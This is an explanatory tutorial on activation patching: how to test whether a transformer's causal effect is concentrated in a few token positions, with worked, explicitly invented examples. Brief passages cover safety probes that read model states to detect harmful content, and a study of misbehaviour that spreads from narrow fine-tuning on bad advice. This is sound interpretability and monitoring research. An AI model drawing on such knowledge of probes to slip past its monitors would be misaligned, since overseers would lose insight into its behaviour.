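# Testing whether a transformer's influence is concentrated in a few token positions

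## What it means for an effect to sit in a few token positions

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Each token has a position in the sequence, and the network computes a separate set of internal states at each position. When a name early in a prompt changes the answer at the end, information about that name has passed through these states. It may have passed through a handful of positions or through most of them. Researchers usually test this by copying the internal states at a few positions from one run of the model into another and measuring how far the second run's answer shifts toward the first run's.

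### Positions, attention and the key-value cache

The states at a position build up layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe them as a residual stream: a long list of numbers that begins as a representation of the token itself, and to which each layer adds its output. For position i and layer l the sum is

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

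where h is the residual stream, a is the output of the attention step and m is the output of a small feed-forward network, the MLP. The MLP at position i works only from the stream at position i. Attention is the one step that mixes positions, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore gives 100 residual streams running side by side, with attention as the only traffic between them.

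An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream at each position. To update position 40, the layer compares the query at position 40 with the keys at positions 1 to 40 and turns the similarity scores into weights that sum to one. It then sums the values using those weights and writes the result into the stream at position 40. In models that write text from left to right, a position can't use information from later ones. The last position is therefore the only one with access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, and the model computes the scores for the next token from that position.

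The position where an effect sits depends on the layer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces this in Llama for questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Overwriting the state at the day's token changes the answer up to about layer 17 but not later, apparently because an attention head in layer 18 copies the day to the last position. By the final layer, every effect sits in the last position because the model computes its output there. A claim that an effect sits in a few positions therefore needs to specify the layer, and it is more informative when it excludes the last position.

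Since information can't flow from later tokens to earlier ones, the keys and values at earlier positions never change once the model has computed them. The model stores them in the key-value cache. It fills the cache while it processes the prompt, and each new token adds one key and one value per attention head in each layer. Later tokens can draw on the context only through this cache. *ManifoldKV* (2026) gives its size as 2 × layers × heads × tokens × head dimension × bytes per number, which for Llama-3.1-8B comes to 8.6 gigabytes at 64,000 tokens, or just over 130 kilobytes per token.

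### Clean runs, corrupted runs and patching

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the basic experiment with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a competent model continues with "Paris". This is the clean run, in which the input contains the information under study and the effect is present. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces a chosen internal state with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run and lets the computation continue. This replacement is called the patch, and the run that supplies the state is called the donor. If the model now outputs "Paris", the patched state held enough information about the landmark to change the answer. Patching by position also requires prompts with the same number of tokens, so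 that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

The usual measure of success is the logit difference. A logit is the model's raw score for a token, before conversion to probabilities, and here the logit difference is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Subtracting cancels anything that raises both scores equally, so a patch that only makes the model more inclined to name a city doesn't change the difference. A logit difference of d means that "Paris" is e^d times as probable as "Rome".

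The difference between the two prompts determines what a patch can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, start from "The Colosseum is in" and vary the donor prompt. Patching in states from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, and patching in states from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence shows where it keeps the language of the prompt. "The effect" therefore always means the effect of one particular difference between two inputs. The effect of the landmark may sit in two positions while the effect of the language sits in all of them.

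Zhang and Nanda trace activation patching, the general name for this technique, to work by Vig and colleagues in 2020. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, the version that made positions prominent, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the representation of the subject, and then restored one state at a time, for every token and layer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the state at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half.

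### Concentrated, localised, or merely unequal

It is easy to confuse three claims when describing such a result. An effect is concentrated if a few positions carry most of it within a prompt. It is localised if we can name the positions in advance and they are of the same kind from prompt to prompt, such as "the last token of the subject". It is unequal if some positions matter more than others, but this is almost always true, so we learn very little from it.

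Any ranking of positions has a top position, so the existence of one is not evidence that the effect is concentrated. Suppose 100 positions contribute to an answer in the proportions 100, 99, 98 and so on down to 1, and that the contributions are additive. The top position then contributes a hundred times as much as the bottom one, and a chart of the effects would show a steep slope. Yet the top five positions together contribute only 490 parts out of 5,050, which is less than 10 percent.

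Published rankings can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *What's in a Name?* (2026), on how language models handle drug names, lists peak patching effects for the medical model Meditron3: 0.273 at the last token of the prompt, 0.176 at the last token of the subject, 0.086 at the token before that, and close to zero at the subject's first token. The two largest effects come from layers 25 and 4, respectively, so they may well reflect the same information at two stages of processing, in which case adding them would count it twice.

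To show that an effect is concentrated in a few positions, an experimenter has to patch those positions together and compare the result with patching every position. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) does this for MolmoAct2, a model that controls a robot from written instructions. At layer 18, patching four text tokens produced 89 percent of the effect of patching all 79. The four were the noun for the target object, the full stop after the instruction, and two instances of "the". Leaving out any one of them lowered the figure to below 75 percent.

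An effect can also sit in a single position in each prompt, with that position varying from prompt to prompt. For example, a model might have to repeat a one-token door code inserted at a random point in 100 tokens of unrelated text. In each of 200 such prompts, the code's position carries the whole effect, say 5 points of logit difference. Each position holds the code in about two of the prompts, so averaging the effect at each position over all 200 gives about 0.05 everywhere. A researcher who looked only at these averages would conclude that the effect was spread over the entire text.

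A milder version of this occurs with real facts. Meng and colleagues' average trace peaks at the last token of the subject, but some of their individual traces do not. The decisive token was "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", "Windows" for the maker of "Windows Media Player", and "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died. In one further case, no token of the subject dominated. *Where To Look?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, finds single image tokens with a large influence on the output, up to 0.80 on average for the strongest token in one model. Similarly, these tokens do not reliably lie on the object that the question is about, so the object's location is not enough to identify them.

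Whether an effect counts as localised also depends on how positions are described. The door code has no fixed slot number, but "the token that holds the code" identifies it in every prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) labels spans of text by role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. This allows the same role to be compared across prompts even when its slot numbers differ.

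*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles in which naming positions by their role works well. Each prompt states some facts ("A is True"), then an expression, then a query. In all four models, influence was concentrated at the tokens that end each part: the truth value in the early layers, the end of the expression in the middle layers, and the end of the query in the late layers. This effect is concentrated and localised, though its position changes with depth. An effect can also be localised without being concentrated, the reverse of the door code example. If sixty tokens of a fixed opening instruction each carried a sixtieth of an effect, its location would be easy to name but would span all sixty positions.

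### What depends on the answer

The distinction between concentration and localisation determines which positions a monitor should read. Many safety monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe in which each component takes its highest-scoring token. This replaces the weighted average used in an earlier design, because averaging dilutes the signal when harmful content fills only a small part of a long context. Such a probe requires only concentration, since it searches every position. A monitor that reads one fixed position would use less compute but would also require localisation.

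Editing has a stricter requirement, because a developer can only protect a position they can identify. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned models to behave in new ways, then had the original model generate answers from the fine-tuned model's key-value cache. Habits such as always answering in German mostly carried over, with sudden jumps at a few positions. These included tokens of the standing instruction and the formatting tokens around the user's message. Those tokens were identical in every training example. The same held, in their small models, for misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training on bad advice. They take this as support for training methods that limit how fine-tuning may change particular positions.

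Eviction methods for the key-value cache score each token's importance and keep only the K highest-scoring tokens, as *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes. Finding that an effect is concentrated in a few positions justifies discarding the other tokens only for that effect on that answer. *KVpop* (2026) warns that tokens which receive little attention now may matter many steps later.

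Researchers' account of the mechanism, that "the last subject token carries the fact", claims both concentration and localisation. The evidence for it has held up in part. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the trace on four models and again finds an early site at that token and a late one at the answer position. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) takes the opposing view. The two are less contradictory than they sound, because restoring one state shows only that this state can bring the answer back, and other positions might have done the same.

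### An invented example and the steps of the test

Suppose a researcher has 200 pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted in each. All follow a single template, so the two prompts in a pair have the same length and position 37 plays the same role throughout. The researcher patches clean states into the corrupted run at one middle layer. A hundred positions are eligible for patching, and the last position is not among them. The average logit differences, all made up, are these:

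| Run | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Clean | 4.0 |
| Corrupted | −1.0 |
| Corrupted, all 100 eligible positions patched | 3.5 |
| Corrupted, top 5 patched, on the prompts that ranked them | 2.0 |
| Corrupted, top 5 patched, on new prompts | 1.25 |
| Corrupted, 5 random positions patched | −0.8 |

At 4.0 the right token is about 55 times as probable as its rival, and at −1.0 the rival is nearly three times as probable as the right token. Patching all 100 positions does not fully restore the value to 4.0 because the last position has already collected some corrupted information by the middle layer, which the patch does not remove.

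The researcher first records the clean and corrupted runs, then patches every eligible position at once to get a ceiling for any smaller set. The researcher then estimates each position's own causal effect, ranks the positions, and chooses the top k, here five. The researcher patches those five together on held-out prompts, which were not used to rank the positions or choose k, and does the same with five random positions. Each result is converted to a recovery fraction, the share of the gap between corrupted and clean output that the patch closes. The researcher compares these fractions to judge whether the effect is concentrated in a few positions.

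A fixed set of five positions, chosen on some prompts and scored on others, can score well only if the effect is concentrated and falls in the same positions across prompts. In the door code example, a single token carries the whole effect every time, but five fixed positions would include that token in only about one new prompt in twenty, the same rate as five random positions.

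## Setting up the patch and computing the recovery fraction

The logit differences in the invented example depend on which internal states the researcher copies, at which layer and in which direction, and on how the corrupted prompts differ from the clean ones. The example's table doesn't show these choices, and changing any one of them can change how concentrated the same effect appears to be.

### Which states to copy, and at which layer

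Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the residual stream first and then moving on to smaller components. Replacing the stream at position 37 after layer 15 replaces everything the first 15 layers wrote there. Replacing the output of a single attention step or MLP changes only what that layer adds and leaves the corrupted information from earlier layers in the stream. The same position can therefore score high in one experiment and low in the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) studies how a model chooses between short-term and long-term options. It patches the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output at every position in all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, using 160 pairs of prompts.

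A researcher can also patch the keys and values, which changes what attention reads from a position without overwriting the position's own residual stream. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) treats the two separately in its formula for restoring one token. The restored key changes how much attention the token receives, and the restored value changes what the layer copies from it. If several attention heads share keys and values, the researcher has to replace both in every shared group. Patching them in one layer changes what attention reads in that layer only, whereas a residual stream patch also changes the keys and values that the position produces in every later layer.

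*Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* (2026) applies such patches to prompts assembled from chunks of text that the model had processed separately, a shortcut that can lead to wrong answers. Replacing the keys and values of all the distracting chunks with those from a full run recovered 41 to 73 percent of the resulting loss on three datasets. Replacing a single distracting chunk made a significant difference in only two of 24 cases. Patching one piece of a prompt at a time can therefore miss an effect that is clear when the pieces are patched together.

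The number of layers patched at once also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, either one layer at a time or in windows of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring layers. The peak effects for the windows were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sums of the single-layer effects. Patching a whole window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between the patched layers, or the layers may jointly compute something that none of them computes alone. In either case, the result applies to the window as a whole rather than to any one layer in it.

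The saved state must also be the same quantity that the patch overwrites. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes an easy way to get this wrong. In one family of transformers, the last entry in the standard list of hidden states is the stream after a final normalisation step. Writing that entry into the output of the last layer inserts the wrong numbers without raising an error.

### Restoring clean states or inserting corrupted ones

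The patches so far insert clean states into the corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising inserts corrupted states into the clean run to see whether the model still answers correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether the patched states are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether they are necessary to maintain it.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose the model needs information from both position 12 and position 37. Restoring position 12 alone does nothing, because position 37 is still corrupted, but corrupting position 12 alone destroys the answer. If either position is enough by itself, restoring position 12 recovers the answer, while corrupting it does nothing, because the model can still use position 37. If ten positions held copies of the same fact, restoring one of them might recover the whole effect and make it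 look concentrated in that position. Noising that position would show that the model can do without it.

For noising, the natural score is the share of the gap that the patch destroys, (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted). *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, uses noising by default and scales its results this way, so 1.0 means the patch has removed the whole preference. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) runs each patch in both directions and reports the average. Averaging loses the distinction between the two cases above. If the model needs both positions, position 12 scores 0 for denoising and 1 for noising. If either position is enough, it scores 1 for denoising and 0 for noising. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so it is better to report the two directions separately. The invented example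 uses denoising only.

### Corrupting the prompt and lining up the positions

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: replacing a word with a similar one, and adding random noise to the word's representation, as Meng and colleagues had done. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the early and middle MLP layers that was two to five times higher than the peak with replacement. But on some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave the sharper peak.

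This may be partly because noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda looked for this disruption in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". On clean prompts, the attention heads that copy the answer gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" produced the same pattern with the names swapped. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 and 0.21. They therefore recommend replacing the word rather than adding noise whenever a suitable replacement is available.

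The results also depend on which words you corrupt. Replacing the second "John" revealed only one of the three heads that copy the answer. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" instead revealed all three with almost every technique tested.

The invented example uses a single template, so its positions line up automatically, but with other data the researcher has to align them. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, a study of how models that accept images read values from bar charts, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) replaced names in the question only with names that had the same number of tokens in the same positions. *reward-lens* accepts texts of different lengths and copies states position by position over the length they share. This works when the texts differ only at the end. If a name near the start is one token longer in one text, every later word shifts by one position, and the patch overwrites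 each later word's state with its neighbour's. Haklay and colleagues avoid this by labelling spans by role, although the researcher still needs a rule for copying a span of three tokens into a span of two.

Keys pose an extra problem because many models encode position in them. *ATTUNER* (2026), on reusing stored keys and values, gives an example in which processing each text at its final position made its keys more similar to those from a full run, raising the average similarity from 0.794 to 0.975. The model could still fail the task, because a text processed on its own lacks the context that came before it.

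### The recovery fraction and its denominator

Written as a formula, the recovery fraction R is:

R = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In the invented example the gap is 4.0 − (−1.0) = 5.0 points of logit difference, and the results are as follows:

| Positions patched | Logit difference | R | Share of the full patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 3.5 | 4.5 / 5.0 = 0.90 | 100% |
| Top 5, on the prompts that ranked them | 2.0 | 3.0 / 5.0 = 0.60 | 67% |
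| 5 at random | −0.8 | 0.2 / 5.0 = 0.04 | 4% |

The last column divides each R by 0.90, the R of the full patch. For the top five, this share is 0.60 / 0.90, or 67 percent. It is a better measure of concentration than R, since no set of eligible positions could recover the missing 0.10. But the share can mislead on its own. If the full patch recovered only 0.09 and the top five 0.06, the share would still be 67 percent, even though neither patch had much effect on the answer. It is therefore best to use the clean–corrupted gap as the denominator for every patch, report the 0.90 next to the 0.60, and add the 67 percent as a further figure.

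The parts' shares of the full patch's recovery don't have to add up to 100 percent. In one version of Niu and colleagues' experiment, on Qwen2.5-VL, the height of a bar differed between two charts. Patching the image tokens for the whole bar recovered 0.950, patching only the area around the changed top recovered 0.912, and patching only the unchanged body below it recovered 0.420. The two parts therefore recovered 96 and 44 percent as much as the full patch. Some tokens on the boundary probably belong to both parts, and the model may also get the same information from either part.

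R can also be below 0 or above 1. If a patch lowered the logit difference to −1.5, R would be −0.10, and the answer would have moved further toward the rival. At 4.5, R would be 1.10, and the patched run would favour the right answer more strongly than the clean run does. This can happen when some components of the model lower the logit difference. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that part of a model can have a larger logit difference than the whole model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a researcher who finds half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may seem to have recovered everything.

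Clipping values outside the range 0 to 1 to the nearest limit distorts the averages. Suppose a random patch gives +0.10 on half of the prompts and −0.10 on the other half. The average is zero, but setting the negative values to zero raises it to 0.05, which is more than the five random positions achieve in the invented example.

### Small gaps and two kinds of average

R is unstable when the clean–corrupted gap is small, because it divides by that gap. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026), tiny changes produced enormous percentages when the scores were close together. The paper's main figures instead show whether the patched model still ranks the correct match above the incorrect one.

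Small gaps also affect how we should average over prompts. Suppose there are only two prompts, with the following logit differences:

| Prompt | Clean | Corrupted | Top 5 patched | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.9 | −1.9 | 3.7 | 5.6 / 9.8 = 0.57 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.2 = 2.00 |
| Average of the logit differences | 4.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 / 5.0 = 0.60 |

Computing R for each prompt and then averaging gives (0.57 + 2.00) / 2 = 1.29. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 0.60. Prompt B causes the discrepancy, although the patch moved its logit difference by only 0.4 points. If the patch had moved it by 0.4 in the other direction, prompt B's R would have been −2.00.

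The ratio of means equals the average of R weighted by each prompt's gap. Prompt B's gap is 0.2 out of a total of 10.0, so it gets 2 percent of the weight. This weighting is appropriate for measuring how much of the total effect a set of positions carries. The mean of ratios weights every prompt equally, which is appropriate for measuring what happens on a typical prompt, but only if the gaps are large enough. The median of the individual fractions is also useful because a few extreme values hardly affect it.

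Researchers use both averages. The original study of the John and Mary task averaged the logit differences over all prompts before computing its recovery of 87 percent, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how models compare numbers, computes a fraction for each prompt and then averages the fractions. Its gaps average 10 to 13 logits, which makes averaging fractions safer, though a few gaps could still be small.

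Niu and colleagues also compute a fraction for each pair. They kept only pairs that both of their models answered correctly before and after the change, and selected 500 for each condition. They didn't clip R, and they report that no pair had a gap below 10⁻⁶. That threshold only prevents division by nearly zero, and prompt B would pass it easily. Selecting pairs by correct answers protects better, because the model's preference has to switch from one answer to the other, but it limits the results to questions the models get right.

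They also report, for each pair, the share of the whole bar's effect that the changed top recovers. The denominator is the whole bar's R, so they leave out pairs where this is close to zero. With the strictest choice of image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, the mean share was 0.857 and the median 0.944, so a minority of low values evidently pulled the mean down. Anyone reporting individual fractions should likewise leave R unclipped, state the exclusion threshold and how many pairs fell below it, and give the median beside the mean.

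### Logit difference, probability or accuracy

The formula works with any numerical outcome, but the outcome can change the conclusion. Take a single prompt with the logit differences of the invented example, and suppose that the right answer and its rival share all of the probability. The right answer's probability is then 0.27 in the corrupted run, 0.88 with the top five patched, 0.97 with all 100 patched, and 0.98 in the clean run. The recovery fractions are:

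| Positions patched | Logit difference | Probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Top 5 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 5 at random | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0 |

Patching the top five positions recovers 67 percent of the full patch's effect measured by logit difference, 87 percent by probability and 100 percent by accuracy. Probability can rise little further once the right answer is well ahead, so by that measure the other 95 positions seem to add almost nothing. Accuracy depends only on whether the right answer is ahead.

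Zhang and Nanda found a similar discrepancy in GPT-2 XL. They added up the effects of patching MLPs at the last token of the subject and divided by the total for the subject's middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompts by replacement, this ratio was 4.33 for probability but only 1.22 for logit difference. The effect therefore looked much more concentrated when measured by probability.

Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the John and Mary task, the corrupted run gave the right name an average probability of only 0.03, so a patch could not lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda missed one such attention head when they used probability, but detected it with logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that if many positions each contribute a little, accuracy attributes the whole effect to the one that happens to push the answer over the threshold.

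They prefer logit difference for these reasons, but it can give false positives. A patch that merely damaged the model, leaving the two answers with equal logits, would raise the logit difference from −1.0 to 0. This would count as a recovery of 0.20 even though no clean information had reached the answer. Checking each answer separately solves this problem. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports the log-probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers alongside the logit difference.

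Some tasks need an outcome that covers more than two tokens. Niu and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, because a number may span several tokens. *Beyond Patching* (2026) includes tasks where any year after a given one is correct, so it subtracts the total probability of the wrong years from that of the right ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the score for the model's original confidence rating with the average score of the nine alternatives. It also computes recovery from the share of trials in which the top-scoring token changes.

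### Layers where the architecture fixes the result

We can predict the results of some patches without running the model. At the input layer, the residual stream at a position depends only on the token there and, in some models, on the position itself. If the two prompts differ in three tokens, patching those three positions together gives an R of exactly 1, and patching any of the others gives 0. The effect looks perfectly concentrated only because the researcher changed just three tokens.

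In a left-to-right model, the positions before the first changed token have the same states in both runs at every layer. Patching them has no effect, which is a reason to leave them out of the eligible positions. Later positions begin to differ as attention spreads the change. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) tracks this by patching the corrupted and uncorrupted positions as two groups at each layer.

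After the last layer, only the final position affects the output, so patching it gives an R of 1 and patching any other position gives 0. A full patch of the residual stream that includes the final position also gives exactly 1 at any layer, because all later computation matches the clean run. In the invented example, the final position is not eligible, so the full patch stays below 1.

Jiang checked the experiment against the result guaranteed at the last layer. The model, Mamba-130M, carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. It had to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even (the Parity task) or how deeply a sequence of brackets was nested (the Dyck task). Jiang patched only the position where the model gave its answer, on 200 pairs of sequences for each of four training runs, and measured the recovery of the correct answer's logit. At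 the final layer, recovery was 1.000 on both tasks in every run. After that layer, the logit depends only on the patched position, so any other value would have pointed to a mistake in the code.

One layer earlier, recovery was 0.975 on Parity and 0.984 on Dyck. High recovery was not guaranteed there, because the final layer could still bring in corrupted information from earlier positions. But a single layer had little chance to do so, so the result is only weak evidence about where the effect was located earlier in the network.

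## Ranking positions by causal effect and choosing the top k

Once the layer, direction and outcome are settled, the researcher must choose which positions to patch at the same time. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 positions out of 100, far too many to try, so researchers score the positions with a faster method and choose those with the highest scores. The method matters because a poor result from the top five may only mean that the ranking missed the right five.

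### The ranking procedures and their cost

The simplest procedure restores one position at a time:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the state at every eligible position.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. For each position, run the corrupted prompt again with the clean state at that position only, and record how far the logit difference rises.
4. Average each position's rise over the prompt pairs and sort.

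To remove one position at a time, the researcher follows the same procedure but noises each position instead of denoising it, then sorts the positions by how much the logit difference falls.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference changes as each number in a state changes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, trace the method to work by Nanda in 2022. For removing position i, the estimate is

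effect(i) ≈ (h_corrupted(i) − h_clean(i)) · ∂L/∂h(i)

where h(i) is the state at position i, L is the logit difference, and the gradient ∂L/∂h(i) comes from the clean run. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. To estimate the effect of restoring a position, swap the two states and take the gradient from the corrupted run. Suppose a state has only two numbers, (3, 1) in the clean run and (1, 2) in the corrupted run, with a gradient of (0.5, −0.25) in the corrupted run. The difference is (2, −1), so the estimated rise is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.25) = 1.25 points.

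Greedy search scores each candidate together with the positions already chosen. The researcher restores each position alone and keeps the best one, then tries each of the other 99 alongside it and adds the best one to the set, and so on until the set has k positions. The search can also run backwards, starting from the full patch and repeatedly dropping the position whose removal lowers the logit difference least.

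| Procedure | Passes per prompt pair | Passes for 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Restore one at a time | 102 forward | 20,400 forward |
| Remove one at a time | 102 forward | 20,400 forward |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 400 forward, 200 backward |
| Greedy search up to 5 positions | 492 forward | 98,400 forward |
| Backward search down to 5 positions | 5,037 forward | 1,007,400 forward |

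Each total includes the two unpatched runs. Restoring and removing can share these, so doing both takes 202 passes per pair. To reduce the number of runs, a greedy search can consider only the 20 highest positions from the restoration ranking, which adds 19 + 18 + 17 + 16 = 70 runs to the original 102. However, a position that has no effect when restored alone would probably not make the top 20.

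### Where the gradient estimate fails

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from one state to the other. Kramár and colleagues describe two common situations in which this assumption makes an important component look unimportant.

One case where a linear estimate fails is saturated attention. If only one key changes, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) of the similarity score between key and query. If the score is 8 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, the weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12. But the curve's slope at 8 is only about 0.0003, so multiplying it by the change of −10 gives an estimated fall of only 0.003.

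The other is cancellation, which can occur when a state raises the logit difference directly but lowers it through its effect on later layers. If the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the total is 0.2. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent gives 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues address both problems in a variant called AtP\*. For queries and keys, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the computation, which adds less compute than two forward passes. To reduce cancellation, they repeat the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values. This takes one backward pass per layer. The correction for queries and keys doesn't apply directly to the invented example, because the patch there replaces the residual stream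 and so changes the queries and keys in every later layer at once.

They also recommend using the estimates only as a filter, then actually patching the components, starting with those that have the highest estimates. This removes false positives but doesn't recover positions whose effects were wrongly estimated to be near zero. They check for such misses by patching random subsets of the remaining components.

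With 100 positions at one layer, exact patching takes little enough compute that there is little reason to estimate the effects instead. Gradient-based estimates become useful when a researcher wants to rank every component in every layer. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model.

### When either position suffices, and when the model needs both

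Even exact single-position effects can give a misleading ranking. Take positions 12 and 37 again, and suppose the other 98 have no effect. The table shows the share of the clean–corrupted gap that each patch recovers or destroys.

| Patch | Either position suffices | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Restore 12 alone | 1 | 0 |
| Restore 37 alone | 1 | 0 |
| Restore both | 1 | 1 |
| Remove 12 alone | 0 | 1 |
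| Remove 37 alone | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 1 | 1 |

If either position suffices, the restoration ranking puts both at the top, while the removal ranking ties them with the 98 that do nothing. With ties broken at random, the top five from the removal ranking would include at least one of the two about 10 percent of the time. If the model needs both, the removal ranking puts them at the top, while the restoration ranking ties them with the rest. The top five from the restoration ranking would then include both by chance about once in 500 attempts.

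Attribution patching misses the same positions. Let x and y be the degree to which positions 12 and 37 are clean, from 0 to 1. A simple formula for recovery is x + y − xy if either position suffices and xy if the model needs both. The slopes with respect to x are 1 − y and y, respectively. In the corrupted run, where y = 0, the slopes are 1 and 0, which match the exact results of restoring position 12. In the clean run, where y = 1, they are 0 and 1, which match the results of removing it.

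Greedy search helps when several positions hold the same information. Suppose positions 12 and 37 hold the same fact, worth 3 points of logit difference, and position 60 holds a different one worth 1 point. The restoration ranking puts 12 and 37 first, and together they recover 3 points. Greedy search chooses one of them and then position 60, recovering 4. But if recovery requires both 12 and 37, every candidate scores 0 in the first round. A greedy search for up to five positions then finds the pair only if it happens to pick one of them in the first four rounds, which has about an 8 percent chance.

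Running both single-position rankings and combining their top positions would cover both cases in the table, but not mixtures of the two. Suppose the model needs two facts, one copied at positions 12 and 13 and the other at 37 and 38. Restoring any one position recovers nothing because the other fact is still missing, and removing any one position has no effect because the other copy of that fact remains. Backward search handles this case because it can drop one copy of each fact without changing the answer, and it then keeps the remaining copies because dropping either would lose the answer.

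Backward search can still end up with a larger set than necessary. If position 12 is enough by itself, and positions 37 and 60 are enough together, the search might drop 12 early and then have to keep both 37 and 60.

The model in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* seems closer to the case where several parts are needed. On 71 pairs of prompts about rewards at different times, corrupting the attention output at layer 24 destroyed about 0.56 of the model's preference, and restoring it recovered about 0.39 less. This gap fits better with components that depend on one another than with redundant encoding, the paper's explanation, because redundancy produces more recovery than disruption in the table above. However, these patches covered whole layers rather than single positions.

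### Why single effects need not add up

The interaction between two positions is the effect of patching both minus the sum of their separate effects. In the table, it is 1 − 2 = −1 if either position suffices and 1 − 0 = +1 if both are necessary. In the invented example, patching the top five together raises the logit difference by 3.0 points on the prompts used to rank them. The positions' separate effects might sum to 4.5 if they hold overlapping information, or to 1.5 if they depend on one another.

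Attention weights must sum to one, so the effects of restoring individual positions don't simply add. Suppose restoring either of two keys alone gives that key 0.6 of the attention. Restoring both gives them about 0.75 in total, not 1.2. The MLPs and normalisation steps are also non-linear.

In *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how far the joint effect of replacing a group of prompt tokens differs from the sum of the tokens' separate effects. They used 200 maths examples and Llama-3.2-3B, replacing tokens first one by one and then in random groups of 2 to 32, and compared the effects on each response token. Their error measure, which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1, rose from 0.213 for groups of 2 to 0.619 for groups of 32. If the sums overestimated the joint effects by the same factor for every response token, the factors would be about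 1.5 and 4.2.

The order of the effects held up somewhat better than their size. The rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, about 0 for unrelated ones) fell from 0.795 to 0.481. The overlap between the top quarters of the two rankings fell from 0.820 to 0.601, still well above the 0.25 or so expected by chance. Wu and colleagues ranked response tokens by their estimated value for training, not prompt positions by their effect on an answer's logit. We therefore can't use their figures to predict the error in a patching experiment, but the figures do suggest that additivity gets worse as more positions change together.

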